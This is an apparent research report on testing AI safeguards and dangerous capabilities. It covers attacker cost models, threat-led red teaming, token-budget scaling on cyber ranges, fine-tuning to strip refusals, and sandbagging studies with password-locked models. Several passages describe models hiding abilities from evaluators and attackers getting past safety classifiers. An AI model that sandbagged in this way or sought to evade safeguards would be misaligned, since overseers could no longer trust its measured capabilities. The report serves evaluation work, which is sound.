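Evaluators can also fix the tester's effort instead of the attacker's. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard that defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work each task requires, so a laboratory can plan an evaluation of a set length. Such a standard would make AI tests easier to compare, but someone would still have to judge which attackers the set amount of work represents.

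### Measuring security by the attacker's cost

Attack-potential scores are one way to estimate a work factor, which compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with a possible attacker's resources. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed the idea in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, using a four-letter password as one example. Such a password could be adequate against a person typing guesses but useless against a computer. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords. A person typing one every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, while a computer trying a million per second would need less than half a second.

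Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the principle applied well to most computer protections. An attacker often gets in by finding a mistake in the software, and nobody can count the steps in that search the way they can count possible passwords. Jailbreaks are similar. Testers can measure how long their own search took, but they can't calculate in advance how long someone else's will take.

The cost of an attack also depends on how many people share it. Suppose it costs *F* to discover a jailbreak and *r* to use it once. If *N* people each use it once, the average cost per person is *F*/*N* + *r*. If discovery costs $200,000, each use costs $10 and there are 1,000 users, the average is $210. A developer that reported only the $200,000 would greatly overstate how well its safeguards protect against everyone who uses the jailbreak after its discoverer.

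O'Donoghue makes a related distinction between devices that share a key, as smartcards often do, and devices with unique keys. An attacker who extracts a shared key from one device compromises the whole class, whereas breaking a device with a unique key leaves the others safe unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack. A universal jailbreak is more like a shared key because it works for anyone who has it. Smartcards are often hard to update, and developers of open-weight models face much the same problem, but the developer of a hosted model can at least try to block a jailbreak for everyone at once.

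Cost estimates can be particularly misleading for states because, as RAND notes, states may already have paid for the tools they need. The estimates can also become outdated. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new factor in estimating how long it takes to find a software weakness and build an attack.

Even an accurate estimate of the resources an attack requires doesn't show whether an attacker would be willing to commit them. The Common Criteria note that highly motivated attackers are likely to acquire the expertise and resources they need, while capable attackers with little motivation may not use theirs. Evaluators have trouble quantifying motivation because a target's value depends on who is judging it.

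Work factor is still a good way to report the result of a safeguard test. "An expert team needed 200 hours" is more informative than "the model passed", if the developer dates the result, describes the team and states that the 200 hours were spent finding a way past the safeguards.

### Copying real attackers

Bank supervisors use "threat-led" tests, which imitate the groups most likely to attack a particular bank. The Bank of England launched such a scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and its European counterpart, TIBER-EU, followed in 2018. EU law now requires significant banks to undergo threat-led tests at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

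The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains the process for testing a bank. First, a threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank, why and by what methods. It also looks for information that an attacker could use, such as employees' leaked passwords. The provider uses its findings to write attack scenarios, and the bank selects at least three. Red-team testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the bank's defenders have to respond as they would to a real attack.

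One of the three scenarios can depart from the intelligence and use methods that nobody has yet seen in a real attack. This helps testers avoid preparing only for past attacks. An AI red team could similarly reserve part of its budget for kinds of misuse that have not happened yet.

The 12 weeks of active testing alone are three times as long as the EU AI code's example of 20 business days. The ECB still doesn't expect testers to match a real attacker, who may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can go on to test its other defences. The bank should not switch off security controls or hand over the final target, and the testers must log any leg-up they receive during the test.

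Leg-ups would transfer well to AI safeguards. Suppose a red team spends six weeks failing to get past a model's first classifier. The developer could show the team a kind of request that the classifier misses, so that the team can attack the remaining safeguards. The team could then report that the first classifier withstood six weeks of attack, and separately describe how the other safeguards performed after the leg-up. If the report didn't mention the leg-up, readers would think the team had got past the first classifier unaided.

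Threat intelligence is harder to transfer because banks have years of evidence about the groups that attack them, while AI developers have very few past cases of people using AI to attempt a catastrophe. Records of misuse on a developer's own service can help testers imitate fraudsters, but they help much less with imitating someone who wants to make a new pathogen.

TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail grade, because the ECB wants banks to learn from them. This may make a bank more willing to accept a difficult test. But an AI developer deciding whether to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer, so it would have to add its own threshold.

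### An attacker chosen by a regulator

Nuclear regulators decide which attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its description of these attackers the "design basis threat". The public version includes well-trained and dedicated attackers with automatic weapons and help from an insider. Details such as the number of attackers are in a restricted version. At least once every three years, a mock assault team attacks each nuclear power plant with simulated weapons while NRC inspectors assess whether the guards can protect its vital equipment. If the exercise exposes a serious weakness, the operator has to correct it.

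A regulator could use this approach to limit AI developers' freedom to choose which attacker they test against. It might, for example, require every developer to show that its safeguards can withstand five specialists with $1 million and three months. Developers could then no longer make a test easier by assuming a weaker attacker, and readers could compare companies' results more fairly.

But the regulator may choose the wrong attacker. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed how the NRC had revised its design basis threat and found that some changes appeared to reflect what the industry considered feasible to defend against, rather than an assessment of the threat itself. AI companies would have a similar reason to lobby the regulator to assume a weak attacker, since a stronger one would mean more expensive safeguards and possibly delayed releases.

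US rules also don't require plant operators to defend against attacks by an enemy state, which are the government's responsibility. An AI regulator could make the same exception, but the government would have fewer ways to help. Soldiers can reinforce a plant under attack but not the safeguards of a chat service, and an attack through ordinary accounts may go unnoticed.

### What AI red teams have not adopted

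*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI red teams have yet to adopt even the basic methods of cyber red-teaming. It draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. All of them reported attacks on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did. Published papers may not reflect what companies do in private. The threat profiles that the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends also show that some ideas from cyber red-teaming have begun to spread.

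Sinha and colleagues are most critical of how AI red teams choose their attackers. Some teams test only the model when an attacker might find it easier to break into the surrounding software. If a team spends all of a 500-hour test on the model, it learns nothing about how well the customer database would withstand an attack. Sinha and colleagues recommend writing an explicit threat model, keeping to it during the test, and regularly updating the attacker profiles with new intelligence and data from the system's use. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also argues for connecting an evaluation's design to a threat model and to the decision it will inform.

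Cyber red teams and the organisations they test also agree on rules of engagement, which cover the scope of the test, the attacker to imitate, legal protection for the testers and what happens to their findings. Sinha and colleagues write that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect researchers who test in good faith. They also describe a weakness that let outsiders extract a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better sharing of such findings would let red teams check for known attacks first and spend the rest of their time on new ones.

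Shared tools would also save time. Cyber red teams have well-maintained collections that automate common tasks, while Sinha and colleagues found that most open-source tools for AI red-teaming were research code that often lacked regular maintenance. This makes hours harder to compare across tests, because a team that starts with good tools may achieve more in 20 hours than a team that has to build everything itself achieves in 100.

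CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agrees in *AI Red Teaming* that AI evaluators should learn from software testers, who have used the relevant methods for more than four decades, rather than start from scratch. According to Sinha and colleagues, critics of this approach think that AI differs too much from ordinary software and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some want separate bug bounties and disclosure centres for AI. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the AI or the software.

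This is a good argument for sharing threat models and rules of engagement. The critics have a stronger case about fixing what a red team finds. Developers can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues accept this and suggest treating such a weakness as a class and each working attack as one example of it. A developer that blocks one jailbreak may therefore have made the next one only slightly harder to find. It would have to test the model again to learn how much effort an attack now takes.

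## How much more a model can do with a larger compute budget

Security scales that describe attackers leave out compute, though an attacker can buy it without recruiting or training anyone. In 2026, AISI and other groups measured how a larger token budget affects a model's performance. Much of the evidence came from cyber tasks, where the gains were large, but gains were close to zero on some medical and software tasks.

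### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can let a model use them all in one attempt (serial scaling) or divide them among ten attempts of 1 million each (parallel scaling). A long attempt gives the model room to fix mistakes, but the record of its work eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. AISI handles this through compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier steps and continues from the summary. Parallel attempts each start from nothing, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but discoveries made in one aren't available to the others.

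McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), giving both the same total number of tokens. They counted ten short attempts as a success if any one of them solved the task. The figures are averages across six models, with totals of 5 million to 30 million tokens per task.

| Benchmark | Subject | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten short attempts |
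|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Splitting the token budget across ten attempts worked better than one long attempt on every benchmark, but on SWE-Bench Pro it helped only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Repairing a large program takes many steps, and a tenth of a small budget can run out before the model finishes. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models answered questions without tools, ten attempts began to do better at about 219,000 tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts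 than with one long one.

Someone also has to recognise which of the ten answers is right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers ten leading models, identifies this as the main limit on parallel scaling, because a model may produce a good answer but be unable to pick it out.

Feedback also matters within a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised success by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. The paper's cyber tests provided this feedback, which is realistic because a hacker can see whether an intrusion worked. It would be generous in a test of biological misuse, where an attacker might need weeks of laboratory work to discover a mistake.

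*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines when an agent should give up on a long attempt and start again. It uses Elo, a rating system from chess, to compare an agent with itself at different budgets. If one set of independent attempts is ten times as large as another, the larger set will contain the best attempt 10 times out of 11. Those odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 Elo points, so each tenfold increase in parallel attempts adds 400 points. Continuing a long attempt is the better use of tokens only while it improves faster than that.

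Agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens across four benchmarks and four agent systems. Their rate of improvement peaked and then declined, so long attempts had no lasting advantage over fresh ones. An attacker who can check the results would do best to let each attempt run for a while, then start another.

### Raising the cap to 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, a modest cap on tokens rarely changed a test's result. Models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes how AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, checked whether this was still true. Each tested models released before November 2025 and models released that month on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt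 and used compaction, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and used something similar to compaction.

Both generations did better with larger budgets, but the newer models gained more and could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolvable for the models.

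AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. Testing with a low token cap can therefore greatly underestimate what a model can do, but the number of tokens needed for each further gain rises steeply.

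AISI paid an average of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from less than $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At the $5 per million tokens used in the earlier examples, a run that used all 50 million tokens would have cost $250, so attackers may be able to afford many more attempts than those examples suggest.

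AISI and Irregular caution that they made too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely. They also couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolding's. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffolding, which suggests that much of the difference came from the models.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026 AISI published a study of how the token cap affects a model's "80% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimated it at several budgets by counting any success that used more tokens than the budget as a failure.

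Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Results at 2.5 million tokens alone could therefore lead readers to underestimate the length of the tasks that the best models can reliably do by a factor of about seven.

The cap also changed how fast AI appeared to be improving. For models from the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double it about every 2.9 months, so over a year it would grow about 17-fold instead of sixfold. The two estimates cover different periods, so this comparison only illustrates how much the cap can matter when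 planning for next year's models.

AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens is too low to show what the best models can do. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI explains that it keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

The suite also had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation beyond the longest task. The 2-hour figure may be too low for the best models, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt even with the lower cap. The evidence that a larger budget extends the horizon is therefore stronger than the evidence for either number.

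The cap matters so much partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI abilities. The results fit a power law, *T* = *c* × *h*ᵏ, where *T* is the number of tokens, *h* is the time the task takes a person, *c* is a constant and *k* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. This means that a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

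AISI's rough examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the formula allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even with *k* at 1, a few thousand tokens would become several million rather than billions. The estimate for week-long tasks could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Individual tasks also varied widely around the trend.

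Still, the relationship explains why a cap affects the longest tasks first. Suppose a model uses 2 million tokens for each hour of expert work and *k* is 1. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop the model partway through any task that takes an expert more than 75 minutes, while a cap of 50 million would be enough for a 25-hour task.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. An agent that uses 20 times as many tokens on a task 20 times as long is no less efficient. So showing that extra tokens make no difference on short tasks isn't enough to show that a red team's budget is large enough for a long attack.

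### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attack takes many connected steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model in AISI's July study completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget takes no special skill, so amateurs could also have achieved AISI's gain of up to 59%.

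In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and finished an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7% to 65%.

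The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a route its designers planted for models to find. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence.

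*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra had a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would have counted as failures under a cap of 50 million tokens, because the median run used more than that. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more tokens or different prompts.

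In other ways, Zero Energy was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. The simulated company was also small, with no real users or cloud services, though Thesis9 points out that a smaller network offers fewer ways in. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards because this was a capability test.

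RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. Defenders could change the effect of a larger budget, since an agent that works for 15 hours gives them that long to notice it. On a range without defenders, an attack loses no points for being slow or noisy.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software. Its successful runs cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

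### What an attacker could afford

Dividing the budgets on RAND's scale of operational capacity by the cost of a run gives a rough idea of how many attempts each kind of attacker could make.

| Level | Total budget | Runs at $10 (AISI's average in March) | Runs at $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | $1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| OC2: lone professional | $10,000 | 1,000 | 59 |
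| OC3: criminal group or insider | $1 million | 100,000 | About 6,000 |
| OC4: standard state operation | $10 million | 1 million | About 60,000 |
| OC5: top-priority state operation | $1 billion | 100 million | About 6 million |

These are upper limits, because the budgets must also cover staff and infrastructure. If a criminal group paid ten professionals $10,000 a month for six months, it would have $400,000 of its $1 million left, enough for 40,000 runs at $10 each. Even so, compute would hardly limit the number of attempts at OC3 and above. An amateur could afford many attempts at AISI's ordinary cyber tasks, but not many at an attack on something like Zero Energy.

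An attacker who can't get past the safeguards of the best models might have to use a weaker open-weight one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute when running the model. At the same price per token, a $10 run would then cost $250, and the amateur could afford four runs. Tokens from a smaller model usually cost less, but MIRI also found that larger models make better use of each token on long, difficult tasks.

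Evaluators must spread their money over many tasks and models. AISI ran ten models on the 71 tasks in the cyber suite that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, with five attempts per task. At $10 each, those 3,550 runs would cost about $35,500, more than three times an OC2 attacker's whole budget. Yet each model got only about $50 worth of attempts at each task. An OC2 attacker who chose one target and one model could make 1,000 attempts.

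If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in five attempts, 63% in 100 and over 99.99% in 1,000. A tester who makes five attempts would probably record a failure on a task that an amateur with $1,000 would more likely than not complete. Five failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 45% per attempt.

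Real attempts may not be independent. Repetition makes a rare success likely, but a model that lacks a skill the attack requires will fail every time for the same reason.

An attacker who concentrates on one target can also choose the model that works best against it. This may not be the newest model, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The attacker can build on earlier attempts too, whereas evaluators run attempts separately to keep them statistically independent. RAND observed one model using the progress a different model had made, which saved time and money.

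Repeated attempts are risky for the attacker, though, because a failed intrusion may alert a real organisation, which can then fix the weakness. Some attackers also prefer to spread their effort across many targets. A criminal group that doesn't care whom it robs could try 1,000 companies once each and return to the most vulnerable. An average success rate across many tasks would be more informative about that group than about a state determined to break into a particular laboratory.

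### Where extra compute adds little

Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where raising the cap from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average for the six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested. But the best of ten short attempts scored far higher than one long attempt, so someone who could recognise the best answer would still benefit from more compute.

On software tasks, the gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues started from the upper end of the budgets used in published tests. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, and going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on TerminalBench. Tests on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam customarily use smaller budgets,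 and raising those budgets added nearly 12 points on average, though the gains varied widely.

Other groups have also found limits. AISI acknowledges results from METR suggesting that gains at high budgets may not continue on all software engineering tasks. MIRI found a plateau for models from every release period it examined. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* reports that long attempts stop improving, but it left out methods that compress an agent's earlier work (compaction). AISI used compaction, which may explain part of the difference between its results and that paper's.

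More spending may also help attackers and defenders unequally. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, and BOTS v1, a defensive exercise in which agents investigate security incidents. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while spending less than some competitors, and additional spending and tool use didn't meaningfully improve results. The defensive agents needed to find the right evidence and check their answers, which a larger budget didn't ensure.

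If one model stops improving as its compute budget grows, that is only weak evidence that the next model will too. On PaperBench, a test of replicating AI research, the best models of April 2025 stopped improving after a few hours of work, but joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, expects the best models of April 2026 to use much larger budgets effectively. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. All ten models tested on AISI's cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens.

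METR (2026) describes a common practice of raising the token limit until success levels off and reporting the score at that point. When success keeps rising, the score depends on where the testers chose to stop. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for such cases. In the meantime, readers need to know the token limit, but McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources on the five benchmarks didn't disclose one.

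## What further training, better tools and expert help add

A higher token cap lets an attacker get more work out of the same model. An attacker can also retrain the model, build better tools around it or find an expert to help. Researchers have measured the effect of training and tools by giving an imagined attacker a fixed budget. They have studied human skill mostly through trials in which some participants had AI and others didn't.

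### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the technique. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20.

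| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on a language benchmark | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Teaching it to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual and maths questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
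| Running it as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times as much |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |

Davidson and colleagues used an estimate of $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000. On RAND's scale, a criminal group at OC3 could afford the larger sum, and a lone professional at OC2 the smaller. Neither sum includes salaries.

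The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on maths questions means that a model does as well on those questions as one trained with 20 times the compute, not that it does as well at everything. Developers now build many of these techniques into their products, so today's attackers start with them and have less left to gain.

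### What $36 of compute added

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured what an attacker could gain from eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. The compute cost less than $36. They assumed the attacker had an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters and an existing agent to run it in, but no help from experts or stronger models. The tasks came from a hacking competition for high-school students. The attacker could practise on 54 of them and was tested on another 36.

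Wei and colleagues tried five ways to improve an agent that solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt: repeating attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, having the model revise its prompt after each failure, retraining it on its own successes, and having it redesign the agent's workflow. The best result within the budget was more than 40% above that rate, which would mean solving over 81% of the tasks.

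Part of that gain came from extra attempts, because the 58% counts one attempt per task and the best result counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. But revising the prompt worked better than repeating the attempt, and each revision took only one more call to the model. A red team that reports the best of ten identical attempts can therefore underestimate what even an attacker with very little money could do.

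The model improved on unseen tasks after retraining on just 33 of its own successful attempts. Training it for twice as long made its attempts more alike, so it solved fewer tasks when it had many tries. Retraining and workflow redesign used more compute than the other methods and required practice tasks similar to the real target.

The gains were largest for targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. A login page that locks accounts after several failures may allow only one serious attempt, so the attacker has to make most of the improvements beforehand. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately.

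This test used an older model and only 36 tasks, all fairly easy, so each task changed the score by nearly three percentage points. It shows that improvements can be very cheap, since an amateur with OC1's $1,000 could pay for the same compute 27 times. It doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain.

### A budget in the millions

OpenAI studied a much richer attacker before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that this attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialised data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate such an attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods.

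The researchers first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero, while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

The biology version improved substantially on many benchmarks. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored higher than human experts. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. The biology version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite being trained specifically for that task.

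In cybersecurity, the extra training added almost nothing. Scores on professional-level competition tasks rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, the model never succeeded without hints. None of the other kinds of training tested, or the ways of choosing among several answers, added more than four percentage points. The model often failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

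Wei and colleagues got a large gain on cyber tasks for $36, while OpenAI got almost none with far better resources. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and their models also had different starting points. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and the model didn't refuse the cyber tasks, so there was less room for improvement. Repeated attempts still helped. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level tasks if it had 367 tries at each, but that many tries is realistic mainly for software that an attacker can copy.

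The retrained biology model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In cybersecurity, every version scored below o3. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss, so even this effort did not clearly make up for a few months of progress.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached the company's "High" threshold in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Both findings supported the decision to release the weights.

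The study may not have reached the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolding and did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An operation at OC4 could match the study's compute budget and also assign 100 people to these problems for a year.

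### Testing elicitation on abilities that researchers have hidden

When a model scores badly, testers often can't tell whether it lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out. Researchers can study this with password-locked models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can use the password to measure what the model can do, then see how much of that ability someone without the password recovers.

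Suppose a locked model scores 20 without the password and 70 with it. If a red team raises the score to 50 without the password, it has recovered (50 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 60%, of the hidden ability. Such a model could serve as the positive control that Kaur recommends. If a team recovers only 60% of an ability it knows is there, its other tests may also miss some of what a model can do.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that training on a few good demonstrations often recovered a model's hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, was somewhat less reliable, but it often worked for testers who had no demonstrations and could judge the model's answers.

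*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. Researchers from AISI, FAR.AI (a research non-profit) and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. One team trained five models, two of which hid abilities on some tasks, and the other team had to work out which models were sandbagging. To mislead the second team, the first also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

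The investigators first spent 160 person-hours prompting the five models, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly suspecting all three honest models. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

Training was much better at recovering abilities than at identifying sandbaggers. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But for a capability test, testers mainly need the higher score, which they can get without knowing why the earlier one was low.

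The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, didn't work. The investigators got their demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. Testers of the world's most capable model may have no stronger model to use, so they might need a human expert who can do the dangerous task correctly, and an afternoon of that expert's work could help them more than weeks of prompting.

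Taylor and colleagues point out that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. Their tasks had clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Two papers from 2026 try to make the test more demanding. *Exploration Hacking*, by Jang, Falck and colleagues, found that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes a model designed to be as resistant as possible to elicitation through training.

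Other researchers are trying to recover abilities by changing a model's internal workings. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 sandbagging models, built from three open-weight ones, to study where in the model the concealment happens. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that needs neither the password nor a correct demonstration. The method could help with tasks that nobody can yet demonstrate, but testers would need access to the model's internals.

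These experiments also matter for developers who try to remove a dangerous ability. Taylor and colleagues note that shallow unlearning may only hide the ability. An attacker with the weights and one good example might restore it, so a red team should attempt this before the developer concludes that the ability is gone.

### How much AI helps novices

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares how well they do. Three trials published in 2026 cover biology and hacking. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers biology tasks on a computer. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran a trial of simulated cyberattacks at RAND for AISI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

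| Trial | Participants | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 biology novices | Up to two months | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |
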